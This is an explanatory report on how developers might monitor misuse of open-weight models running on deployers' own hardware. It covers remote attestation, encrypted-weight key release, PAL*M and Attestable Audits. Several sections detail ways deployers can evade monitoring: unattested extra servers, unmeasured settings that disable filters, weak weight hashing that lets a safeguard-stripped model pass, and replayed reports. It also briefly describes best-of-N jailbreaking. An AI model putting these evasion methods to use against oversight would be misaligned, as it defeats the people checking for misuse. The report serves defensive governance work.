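# Monitoring misuse of open-weight AI models that run on the deployer's own hardware

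## What developers can see of hosted models, and what they lose when weights run locally

Misuse monitoring means observing how people use an AI model in order to detect, stop or investigate harmful use. A company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access through a chat window or a programming interface (an API) can do this routinely, because every request passes through its machines. When other people have the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and run them on their own machines, the company learns how they use it only if someone tells it.

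An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The deployer is the person or organisation that runs the model and controls the machine. On-premises deployment means running a model on hardware controlled by the organisation that uses it. Hosting companies also offer open-weight models from their own servers. In that case the host is the deployer and can monitor its customers much as the developer of a closed model can. Monitoring is harder when the user is also the deployer.

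Four technical proposals would restore some of the visibility that developers lose when weights run locally. An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement that lets a distant party check which software the enclave has loaded. A signed runtime is software for running models that a device accepts only if an approved party has cryptographically signed it. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much a published result, such as a usage total, can reveal about any one contributor, in practice by adding random noise to the figures before reporting them. How much each proposal helps depends on what the monitoring party wants to know and how the deployer behaves.

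### What a host sees and what it can do

By default, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, logs all use of its API to monitor for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or preventing harm requires it. The logs may include prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are automated filters that label text as potentially harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers on users' inputs and Claude's answers, and summarises large volumes of conversations to find patterns of misuse. Because each request comes from an account, the host can piece together what one customer did over several weeks, or what seemingly unrelated customers have in common.

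Much misuse can't be detected from a single request, so a filter that checks one prompt at a time would miss most of it. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and data-extortion campaigns can also be detected only when classifiers analyze many requests together.

When a host detects possible misuse, it can act on it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators review the activity, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and then ban the accounts. They use the findings to improve the classifiers and share them with governments and other companies where relevant. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals, and overturned 42,000 bans.

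Bans do not always keep misusers out, however. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts to resell access to Claude. Networks of this type replace each banned account with a new one. A host also sees only the activity on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the company was increasingly finding threat actors who appeared to spread their work over several models.

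Some hosted customers do not let the provider keep their text. OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their content from the monitoring logs, an arrangement it calls zero data retention, but it reserves the right to withdraw this for specific customers and models. Anthropic has been stricter with its strongest models. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), business customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must accept 30 days' retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of them, especially in regulated industries, found that difficult. Both companies are now introducing systems that can keep the monitoring data on infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic planned to phase its version in from autumn 2026. The provider still serves the model under these systems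 and can still cut the customer off, so they differ from on-premises deployment.

### The Russian and Iranian accounts

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to two covert influence campaigns. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators wrote mostly in Russian and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. They used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and to help run a bogus research centre in Latin America. The centre's local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The Iranian operators wrote mainly in Persian and ran seven fake journalist personas. OpenAI traced nearly 100 articles under those names, published or republished in roughly a dozen outlets,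 the earliest from July 2025.

Much of what the Russian campaign published was not AI-generated. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and those reports revealed work done without the model. In one report, the operators described impersonating an educational authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet had covered one such event, and a Polish report on it had prompted a response from a member of the European Parliament.

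OpenAI could not have learned any of this from a count of requests. An automatic filter might well have missed it too, since a request to tidy up a memo breaks no obvious rule. OpenAI needed the text, an account to tie it to, and people who could compare the claims with what had appeared in public. Even then, it could not establish who was behind the Iranian accounts.

### Three ways for weights to leave the developer

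Discussions of "open" or "local" models often run together three arrangements that leave the developer with quite different powers.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-weight model" to mean a model under the most permissive form of release, in which anyone can download the weights. The developer does not know who has a copy. The framework, published in November 2026, is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

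A developer can instead give the weights only to users it has vetted, which Tse and colleagues call controlled download. The developer then knows who received a copy and can bind them by contract. It still cannot see what they do with the model, and a single leak has the same effect as releasing the weights openly. Vetting may also be only a stage before full release. Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, later opened broader access and an API, and published the full weights once its safety evaluations were complete.

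In the remaining arrangement, the developer sends encrypted weights to the customer's hardware and releases the key only to a machine that has passed an attestation. The customer is not supposed to be able to read or copy the weights, so the model is not open-weight in the ordinary sense. Tse and colleagues consider encrypted parameters and key management on the graphics processor conceptually promising, but say nobody has yet demonstrated them at the scale of frontier models.

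A developer that distributes encrypted weights can release the key only on the condition that the customer runs the monitoring software. It can't impose that condition on someone who already has the unencrypted weights, because that person needs nothing further from the developer.

### What the developer loses

Tse and colleagues write that once a model is publicly available for download, its developer can no longer monitor how people use it, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. The developer also cannot tell when someone has removed the safeguards and retrained the model for harm. A host can check its customers' identities and filter their prompts and the model's answers only because it controls the interface between user and model, and the developer gives up that control by releasing the weights.

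Developers who release a model's weights also lose the ability to recall it. They can choose to open a closed model later, but they cannot reverse that choice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes the same point, but adds that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread. A host can also roll out a fix to everybody at once, whereas a fix to downloaded weights, as Tse and colleagues note, works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

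When a model runs locally, its developer loses a means of attribution because it no longer holds the text the model generates. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account, linked to a Russian propaganda network, that generated seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. They could make the match because OpenAI held the original text. Had the operator used a local model, the only record would have been on the operator's own disk. Outside tips also lose much of their value. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an inquiry into a Cambodian scam operation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. The developer of a downloaded model could receive the same lead and have no logs to search.

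The February 2026 report also gives a rare account of possible misuse of locally run models. A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Investigators then found matching hashtags and memes online, and the memes did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. Other reports by this user described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province and systematic use of locally deployed open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI could not confirm the claim about local models, which it learned of only because the user pasted the reports into a hosted service.

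Tse and colleagues observe that hosts have only a narrow view of what customers finally do with a model's output, and that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further) through the API. Developers of open models can gather indirect signals of misuse, for instance from abuse of comparable hosted systems, but the framework acknowledges that these signals do not close the gap in visibility. This admission carries some weight because Z.AI has a commercial interest in making open release look manageable.

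### Four things a watcher might learn

A developer or regulator who wants some visibility into a local deployment could be asking for any of four things, and they differ greatly in how useful and how intrusive they are:

- which software runs, meaning which version of the model is loaded and with what filters and logging around it;
- total usage, such as the number of requests the model answered in a month;
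- flagged incidents, meaning that a classifier raised an alarm of a certain type and severity, without the text that set it off;
- content, the prompts and responses themselves.

The other items depend on knowing which software runs, though that knowledge alone reveals no misuse. If the deployer has altered the software, its counts and alarms are no more reliable than the deployer's word. Even unaltered software can report only on the requests that reach it. Coverage is the share of a deployer's model runs that pass through the monitored software. A host automatically has full coverage of its own service, but a deployer with a plain copy of the weights can run a second, unmonitored copy on another machine.

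A developer might see a sudden surge in total usage but could not tell from that figure whether a hospital had a busy month or someone ran a spam campaign. Flagged incidents are more useful to an investigator, and OpenAI has begun to test how well they work when it cannot see the content. Its Private Safety Processing, previewed in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), lets automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. OpenAI receives only an alert's category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert, can investigate it in its own records, and may choose to share more. This leaves the investigation largely to the customer, even when the customer is responsible for the misuse. OpenAI can still respond to an alert by cutting off access, but the developer of a model running on someone else's hardware may be unable to do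 that.

### Three kinds of deployer

The willing deployer would accept some monitoring if it does not give away secrets. A hospital or bank may run a model locally simply because its data must not leave the premises, a benefit of open weights that Tse and colleagues emphasise. Misuse there is more likely to come from an employee, a customer or an intruder than from the organisation itself, so the organisation has its own reasons to want alarms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who spent roughly three weeks using an API key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations. An intruder could use a poorly guarded local server in much the same way.

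Careless deployers intend no harm but do not check for misuse. They may never install a filter or apply an update, and they may weaken a model's safeguards without knowing it, since even fine-tuning on ordinary data can have that effect. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, argues that many organisations adopting open-weight models are not addressing the risks. Defaults matter most for this group. Anyone can easily disable the safeguards that developers ship with open weights, but the UK AI Security Institute still considers them useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse. Monitoring that is switched on by default would probably reach many careless deployers, because they would not bother to turn it off.

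A malicious deployer controls the machine and will alter or remove any monitoring software on it. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the modified model for less skilled users to download and run as is. None of these deployers has any reason to install monitoring software voluntarily, so a monitoring mechanism can reach them only if the model or the hardware will not work without it.

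## How remote attestation works and what it proves about a local server

Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own server and has agreed to use approved software that filters requests and logs alarms. With remote attestation, the developer can check that the server loaded this software instead of taking the hospital's word for it.

*RFC 9334*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, set out the general scheme in 2023. It calls the machine that reports on itself the attester, the party that checks the report the verifier, and the party that acts on the result the relying party. Here the hospital's server is the attester. The developer could be both verifier and relying party, or leave the checking to a specialist service.

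### The steps of the protocol

The processor first hashes the software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing even one character of the data changes the fingerprint. The hash of the software loaded into an enclave is called the enclave's measurement. On a server, the enclave is usually a confidential virtual machine, which can hold an operating system. Meta uses AMD processors to run AI features on private WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. Its *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how the processor hashes the memory holding the virtual machine's image and records the result as a "launch digest".

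Start-up can also happen in stages. Birkholz and colleagues describe a layered scheme in which each stage hashes the next before starting it, so the firmware hashes the bootloader and the bootloader hashes the core of the operating system. An altered bootloader could record a false hash for the operating system, but the firmware would already have recorded the bootloader's hash.

Next, the verifier sends a new random number, which the chip includes in the report it signs. Otherwise a deployer could run the approved software once, save the report and present it again whenever anyone asked. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found a gap of this kind when it audited Meta's system before launch. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who compromised one enclave (also called a trusted execution environment, or TEE) once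 could have reused its report indefinitely. Meta now ties every report to a random value from the user's connection. The random number shows only that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent it. The measurement in the report may still date from a launch weeks earlier.

The chip then signs the report with a key derived from its firmware version numbers and a secret that AMD fuses into each chip. A chip with outdated firmware therefore signs with a different key from an updated one.

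The verifier checks the signature by following a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer's root key. It must also check that the manufacturer has not revoked any of the certificates and that the firmware is recent enough, because old firmware may have known vulnerabilities. WhatsApp's original check took the firmware version from the report, where compromised firmware could have entered a false number. It now takes the version from AMD's signed certificate.

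Finally, the verifier compares the measurement with a list of approved values. If it finds a match, the relying party can, for example, accept the server's usage figures or release the key to encrypted weights.

### Adding the GPU

Language models do most of their computing on graphics processors (GPUs), which lie outside the main processor's enclave. An attestation report from the main processor alone would therefore not cover the GPUs.

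NVIDIA's H100 GPU can produce its own report. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture. The GPU's signed report contains its identity, measurements of its firmware and its current security settings. The confidential virtual machine and the GPU also agree on encryption keys, which they then use to encrypt the data that passes between them. This ties the computation to the GPU that produced the report, so the deployer can't show the verifier one GPU and use another.

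Intel offers a service that combines the two reports (Intel, 2026). Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to Intel. Intel checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA, which compares it with reference values for its firmware and drivers. Intel then issues one signed result containing both verdicts. A request can cover up to eight GPUs, and the service supports on-premises hardware as well as some clouds, so a hospital or bank could already use it on its own machines.

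In Meta's system, the virtual machine checks the GPU during startup and shuts down if the check fails. The measured software includes the code that performs this check, so a verifier that approves the measurement also confirms that the machine checked its GPU.

Outsiders can inspect little of the GPU side. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct NVIDIA's design from patents, presentations and their own experiments, because only the kernel driver module is open source. Their sources disagreed about which of two processors inside the GPU produces the attestation report. Models too large for one GPU have another weak point on the H100's generation of hardware, because the fast links between GPUs carry data unencrypted. Meta points out that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation supports encrypting them.

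### What a pass establishes

When the check succeeds, the verifier knows that the approved software started inside an enclave on a genuine chip with acceptable firmware. A hospital could use this to show that it installed the promised filters. The verifier would also notice if a careless deployer had never applied an update.

Attestation shows the verifier which software a server is running, but not whether that software is any good. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". A server running an approved misuse filter will pass every time, even if the filter misses most requests for phishing emails. Passing also doesn't show what people asked the model to do.

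An attestation report may not cover later changes either. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces a report. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, gives the example of an operating system compromised after start-up, which could then alter programs or configuration files without changing the launch measurement. Asking for a new report would not reveal this, since the chip would sign the same launch measurement again. Designers reduce the risk by removing tools that could change the system, such as remote login and package managers, and by having the first program that runs enforce a fixed configuration. These precautions still depend on an operating system without exploitable bugs.

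### Data left out of the measurement

Even at launch, the measurement covers only what the designers chose to hash. In the WhatsApp audit, Trail of Bits found that the system loaded some configuration files after taking the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used these files to run unapproved code, such as code that copied every message to another server, and attestation would still have passed. The auditors also found that the measurement omitted the tables an operating system uses to identify the hardware present. Forged tables could have given a fake device access to protected memory. Meta now restricts what the configuration files may contain and verifies the hardware tables as part of the measured start-up.

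Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) describes an audit that took 12 weeks of effort and produced 28 findings, eight of them high severity. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16, partly addressed four, and left the other eight, all minor, unresolved. Trail of Bits regards the problems as implementation mistakes rather than flaws in the idea of enclaves, but expects other teams to repeat them. If a company with Meta's resources needed an outside audit to find these problems, a smaller developer of monitoring software would probably need one too.

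Meta had to guard against an insider who controlled the machine hosting the enclave. A deployer has the same control over its own server, but may have the simpler aim of switching off the misuse filter rather than reading secret messages. If the measurement doesn't cover the setting that turns on the filter, the deployer can turn the filter off and still pass attestation. Gloria Z considers such omissions perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, because a deployer can exploit them without attacking the cryptography or the chip.

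Model weights are usually too large to include in the launch image, so the software loads them afterwards and has to hash them separately. Gloria Z warns that a badly designed scheme could give two different models the same hash, for instance by ignoring the order of the weights or by hashing too early in the loading process. A deployer could then run a version of the model with its safeguards trained away, and the verifier would record it as the original.

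### Connecting the hash to source code

A hash identifies a program without revealing what the program does. An auditor reads source code, but the server runs a compiled program, so the auditor needs to know that the program was compiled from that source. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file and therefore an identical hash. The auditor can then compile the source and compare its hash with the server's.

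Both sides have a reason to want this. The verifier needs to know that the approved hash belongs to the version with the filters. The hospital needs to know that the monitoring software sends out only what the developer promised, since the hospital and the developer have equally little reason to take each other's word.

Fully reproducible builds are still unusual, according to Gloria Z, because small details of the machine that compiles a program often end up in the result. Many projects instead use a trusted build service that certifies which source code a program was built from, which means trusting one more company. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards reproducible builds but had not fully achieved them. Meta's client apps do check each measurement against a log of approved software that a third party, currently Cloudflare, maintains, which makes it difficult to give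 one user a special version unnoticed.

The amount of code to audit also matters. Xie and colleagues built a relay that passes requests to AI providers from inside an enclave, and they kept the part that handles users' text to 851 lines. In a small trial, they planted ten violations of the relay's security rules and had two AI coding agents look for them. One found eight and the other found all ten. Auditing a local model server would be a much bigger job because the server needs an operating system, a GPU driver and the software that runs the model. Part of NVIDIA's software is also closed source, so an auditor could not read all of it.

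### Dependence on the chip makers

Every certificate chain ends at a key that AMD, Intel or NVIDIA controls. Gloria Z explains that anyone who has a chip's secret key, or can certify a new one, could in principle sign a valid report for any software without having the chip. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers who compromised the process that puts keys into chips could forge evidence. A deployer who managed to extract the key from its own server could also forge reports.

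Trusting the chip maker may be acceptable for a developer checking on a hospital, since Intel is unlikely to help the hospital cheat. The risk is greater for a government verifying another country's compliance. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors based in one country would probably be unacceptable in that case, and she regards the vendors' control of the keys as the biggest unsolved question. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan would let outsiders inspect more of the hardware, but someone would still have to put the keys into the chips.

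Attestation still depends on NVIDIA after the chip has left the factory, because NVIDIA runs the services that verify GPU reports, supply the reference values and confirm that certificates remain valid. Intel warns that its combined check returns no result if NVIDIA's verification service is unavailable. Customers can verify the GPU evidence locally instead, but the local verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A bank that keeps its model server off the internet would need some way to exchange this data, and whoever checks the reports would have to decide how to treat a server that fails to report because of an outage.

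### Attesting individual answers: PAL\*M

Ordinary attestation covers the software present at launch, but researchers have also built systems that attest what the software did afterwards. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one for large language models that can attest a single answer, a chat session, a round of fine-tuning or the result of an evaluation.

To attest a single answer, the software inside the enclave hashes the prompt *q*, the model *M*, the tokenizer *T* (which converts text into numbers for the model) and the response *r*. It attests that *r* = *M*(*T*(*q*)), meaning that this model produced this response to this prompt. The software puts the hashes into the processor's report with the name of the operation and a challenge from the requester, and it also includes the GPU's attestation. On Intel's hardware, a separate enclave supplied by Intel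 then checks and signs the report. For a chat session, the evidence also includes a hash of the conversation so far. The requester later passes the evidence to the verifier, which takes no part in the exchange.

A verifier can receive the hashes without the text. If investigators later obtain a transcript, they can check that the deployer has not edited it and that the named model produced the answers. This would be valuable in an inquiry into suspected misuse, but nobody could tell from the hashes alone that an inquiry was needed.

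Fine-tuning required a different kind of hash. Training software often reads records from disk in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M instead hashes each record *d* together with its position *i* and multiplies the results, working with remainders after division by a large prime number:

H = h(*d*₁, 1) × h(*d*₂, 2) × … × h(*d*ₙ, *n*)

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so reading the records in random order does not change the product. The product also includes each record's position, so it changes if someone swaps two records on the disk. A verifier can therefore establish which data went into a modified model, if the deployer fine-tuned it inside PAL\*M.

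Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the cost on a server with an Intel processor and one H100. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open-weight model:

| Task | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | PAL\*M's share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt test | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 66.4% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | 227.0 seconds | 256.2 seconds | 11.4% |
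| Fine-tuning, data in memory | 268.3 minutes | 268.8 minutes | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning, data read from disk | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes | 1.4% |

Hashing took about 27 seconds in the single-prompt test and 28 seconds in the chat session, so most of that seems to be a fixed amount of time spent hashing the model. In a long session, it becomes a small share of the total time. Producing the signed evidence took less than a second in both cases. For two smaller models, PAL\*M accounted for 3.8% and 6.7% of the time in a chat session. All the comparison runs also took place inside an Intel enclave, so these figures don't include any slowdown from the enclave itself.

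The researchers also used a protocol-checking program to prove that a dishonest operator could not forge or replay the evidence. Their proof assumes that the hardware works as intended and excludes physical attacks. That is a large assumption when the deployer keeps the server in its own building and has physical access to it.

### Attesting a safety test: Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to show that a model has undergone a particular safety test. The model's provider sends its encrypted weights to an enclave, and an auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. Neither can see the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links hashes of the model, the code and the questions to the score. When someone later uses the model, a second enclave checks that its hash matches the audited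 one and stops if it does not. Users receive evidence linking their prompt and the response to the model and its score.

A regulator could use attestation to confirm that a deployer is running a tested model rather than an altered one. The audit score measures how the model did on the auditor's questions and doesn't indicate what a particular deployer's users ask it.

The prototype ran in Amazon's cloud rather than on premises, in a type of enclave with no access to a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The researchers report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7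 times as much as a GPU, but their prices show that the second figure compares a processor *without* an enclave to the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from the lack of a GPU, and they expect that GPU support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

To partly reduce dependence on one chip maker, they also suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware and letting each party choose which result to believe. But the model and the test questions would then be in several enclaves, and a break in any one of them would expose both.

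### The eighth server

Suppose a deployer owns eight identical servers, each able to answer 10,000 requests a day, and attests seven of them. Suppose also that the attestation is perfect, with complete measurements, honest chip makers and no bugs. If all eight servers run at full capacity, the monitored software handles 70,000 of 80,000 requests, or 87.5%. If the seven attested servers run at half capacity and the eighth runs at full capacity, that share falls to 35,000 of 45,000, or 78%. If the deployer sends every harmful request to the eighth server, the monitoring catches no misuse, however large the share of requests it covers.

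The verifier receives seven valid passes in all three cases. It can't calculate the coverage, because it has no information about how many requests the eighth server answers or even whether that server exists. Requesting attestations more often would only produce more true reports about the other seven.

This can happen even if the deployer is not malicious. A hospital's research department might keep a test copy of the model on a machine that nobody thought to register, and a dishonest employee or an intruder would have good reason to use that one. Because the model is open-weight, the eighth server needs only the hardware to run it, without an enclave.

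A server that has passed attestation can also be used without monitoring. Gloria Z points out that the software managing the server's virtual machines could start a second one with a different model or no monitoring. The attested virtual machine could not detect the second one, because the enclave is designed to isolate them from each other. Spare GPUs could also do other work while the rest pass their checks.

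Gloria Z illustrates the problem with a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator conceals 1% of this capacity, it has the equivalent of 100 GPUs, or 10¹⁷ operations a second, and can perform 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. (She rounds this to about 100 days and calls it a rough estimate.) 10²⁴ operations is a threshold in an international treaty meant to restrict the development of dangerous AI, proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose fellowship programme supported her essay.

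Misuse of an existing model can need far less computing. The 50-prompt chat session in the PAL\*M experiments took 227 seconds on one H100 without the added hashing. Even at 10¹⁵ operations per second, the session would have used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a four-millionth of the treaty threshold. At the same pace, a single hidden GPU could answer about 2.2 million prompts in 116 days. The propaganda account that OpenAI caught got seven tweets from one prompt. An inspection system that reliably found any concealed training project above the treaty's limit could still miss a very large influence or fraud operation.

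Gloria Z discusses several ways to detect undeclared computing. Inspectors could compare a site's power use and network traffic with the work it declares, or send a GPU surprise challenges that it can answer in time only if it already holds the declared model in memory. She says detecting undeclared computing has no settled solution, even for a data centre at a known location. An undeclared server in another building would escape these checks unless the developer had kept the weights encrypted and released the key only to attested machines.

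## Delivering encrypted models that run only inside an enclave

A deployer that has only encrypted weights gains nothing from an undeclared server, because no server can read the weights without a key. Under key release, the developer provides the key only after a successful attestation. Every server, including the eighth one in the earlier example, must therefore load the approved software before it can run the model. Monitoring covers every server running the model as long as the enclave keeps the weights secret and nobody has a readable copy.

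### One delivery, step by step

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a general design for key release. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a version for servers on the customer's premises. The two designs are similar enough that a single example, a delivery to the hospital, can illustrate both.

The developer first builds and signs the software that will run inside the enclave, and lists its measurement as approved. The hospital can reverse-engineer this software, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn developers not to put any secrets in it. The software only has to load whatever model it receives and answer requests, so it can serve many models.

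The developer then encrypts the weights with a data key. It usually encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays in a secure key store. The hospital can keep the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key on ordinary disks, because neither can be used without the second key.

When the hospital starts the server, the machine sends signed evidence about its processor, GPU and software to a verifier. The evidence includes the public half of a temporary key pair that the enclave has just generated. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public half, but only the enclave has the private half needed to read it.

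The verifier checks the evidence against the developer's policy, which in NVIDIA's version also rules out machines with a security feature switched off. If the evidence satisfies the policy, a service called a key broker has the key store decrypt the data key, re-encrypts it with the enclave's public key, and sends it to the server. The hospital's network carries this message, but the hospital cannot read it. The enclave then decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts accepting requests.

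### Refusing the next key

The developer can't easily take back a key it has released. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. A server that stays on could therefore keep running the model after the developer withdraws its approval.

The developer might refuse to release the key because it has removed an old version of the monitoring software from the approved list, or because it has decided to stop dealing with that customer. The refusal takes effect when the server restarts and needs the key again, or when the deployer wants a newer model.

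The developer could also have the software stop after a fixed period, but that would require a clock that the deployer cannot set back. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites work by Wilde and colleagues that gives enclaves trusted time and prevents anyone from restoring an older state, while adding only about 750 lines of trusted code. However, the published timings for moving an enclave to another machine are for enclaves with up to 16 kilobytes of state, and a language model's weights take up many gigabytes.

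How easily the developer can change its policy depends on where the key store is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places:

- A cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who took over the administrator's account could grant themselves access with a simple policy edit.
- The developer can run its own key store, which avoids that risk, but it must then secure the keys and check attestations correctly, and the enclave must be able to reach the store over a network.
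- The key store can run inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. This is harder to build, partly because some enclaves have no storage that survives a restart.

NVIDIA's version puts the key store on the customer's premises, and the developer loads the keys and the policy into it. This would suit a bank that keeps its model server off the internet. But to refuse a key, the developer would have to update a machine in the bank's building.

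For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key store offline and connecting it only when someone needs to start the model. They also recommend logging every use of the store. A developer could see from this log that a customer had started 50 servers when it had declared five. The log would not record anything about the requests those servers answered, and a single entry might cover months of use.

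### NVIDIA's trust table

NVIDIA's reference architecture describes how to run proprietary models on hardware that the customer controls. NVIDIA presents it as an alternative to APIs, which protect only the developer's weights, and to open weights, which protect only the customer's data. The design is meant to protect both the weights and the data, and it prevents the developer from seeing the customer's inputs or the model's outputs.

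NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one validated version, which uses software from the security company Fortanix to check attestations and manage keys. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists several adopters. Deepgram uses the technology, together with Fortanix, to protect voice models on the premises of regulated businesses. Dell and SpaceXAI use it to protect proprietary weights on company servers.

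NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party controls and what the design keeps from it. These are the four entries that matter most for monitoring:

| Party | What it controls | What the design keeps from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the software in the enclave and the key-release policy | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Enterprise customer | Who may use the model, what data goes in, and what to log and keep | Readable weights and the keys to them |
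| Platform operator | The physical server, its network and its storage | Readable weights, keys and the enclave's memory |
| Key-release authority | The approved measurements and the checks before release | Administration of the server, by default |

In an on-premises deployment, the hospital could be both the customer and the platform operator. The developer, as the model provider, learns from the attestation that the approved software has started. It doesn't learn how many requests the model answers, whether a filter has raised an alarm, or what anyone has typed. NVIDIA also makes the customer responsible for collecting telemetry, the automatic reports that software sends about its own operation. The architecture therefore protects the weights but doesn't let the developer see how people use them.

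The hardware does not enforce this part of the table, though. The developer builds the software that runs inside the enclave and could write it to record every prompt. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against malicious software from the model provider, or against an application that logs what users send. The customer has to rely on auditing the software and controlling which data leaves its network.

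NVIDIA also expects the parties to agree on logging rules and permitted network connections as part of the deal. A developer could therefore require a monthly usage count before it released the key. Customers might not accept this, since many choose such an arrangement to keep the developer away from their data.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems inside enclaves, released an open standard for providing decryption keys. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the standard, called the Weight Custody Manifest, lets a developer set the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the developer's model weights. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that the standard "protects the model from the customer",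 whereas existing products protect the customer from the model.

The exchange is much like the delivery to the hospital. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also built its developer tools twice, independently, and got identical output across 5,948 files.

The public demo shows much less than this. It runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary Python program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 conformance tests, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, all use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. A developer that passes all 91 knows that its code follows the protocol's logic, but it still has to test the machine on which it plans to run the model.

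According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE acknowledges the published physical attacks on such chips and does not claim to have solved the problem of stolen signing keys.

### A classifier inside the enclave

The Weight Custody Manifest and NVIDIA's architecture both control who can run a model. To learn anything about misuse, the developer would have to include a classifier in the approved software. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component that can read prompts or responses to run inside the attested boundary, so the classifier would have to run there. If the measurement covered the classifier and its settings, a deployer that removed or disabled it would not receive a key.

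In the system Gloria Z outlines, the software would pass every input through classifiers, record how much computing each run used, and regularly add a summary to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The prompts can stay inside the enclave. The software could send the developer only a count, such as the number of alarms in a month, or a flag for each alarm with its category and severity.

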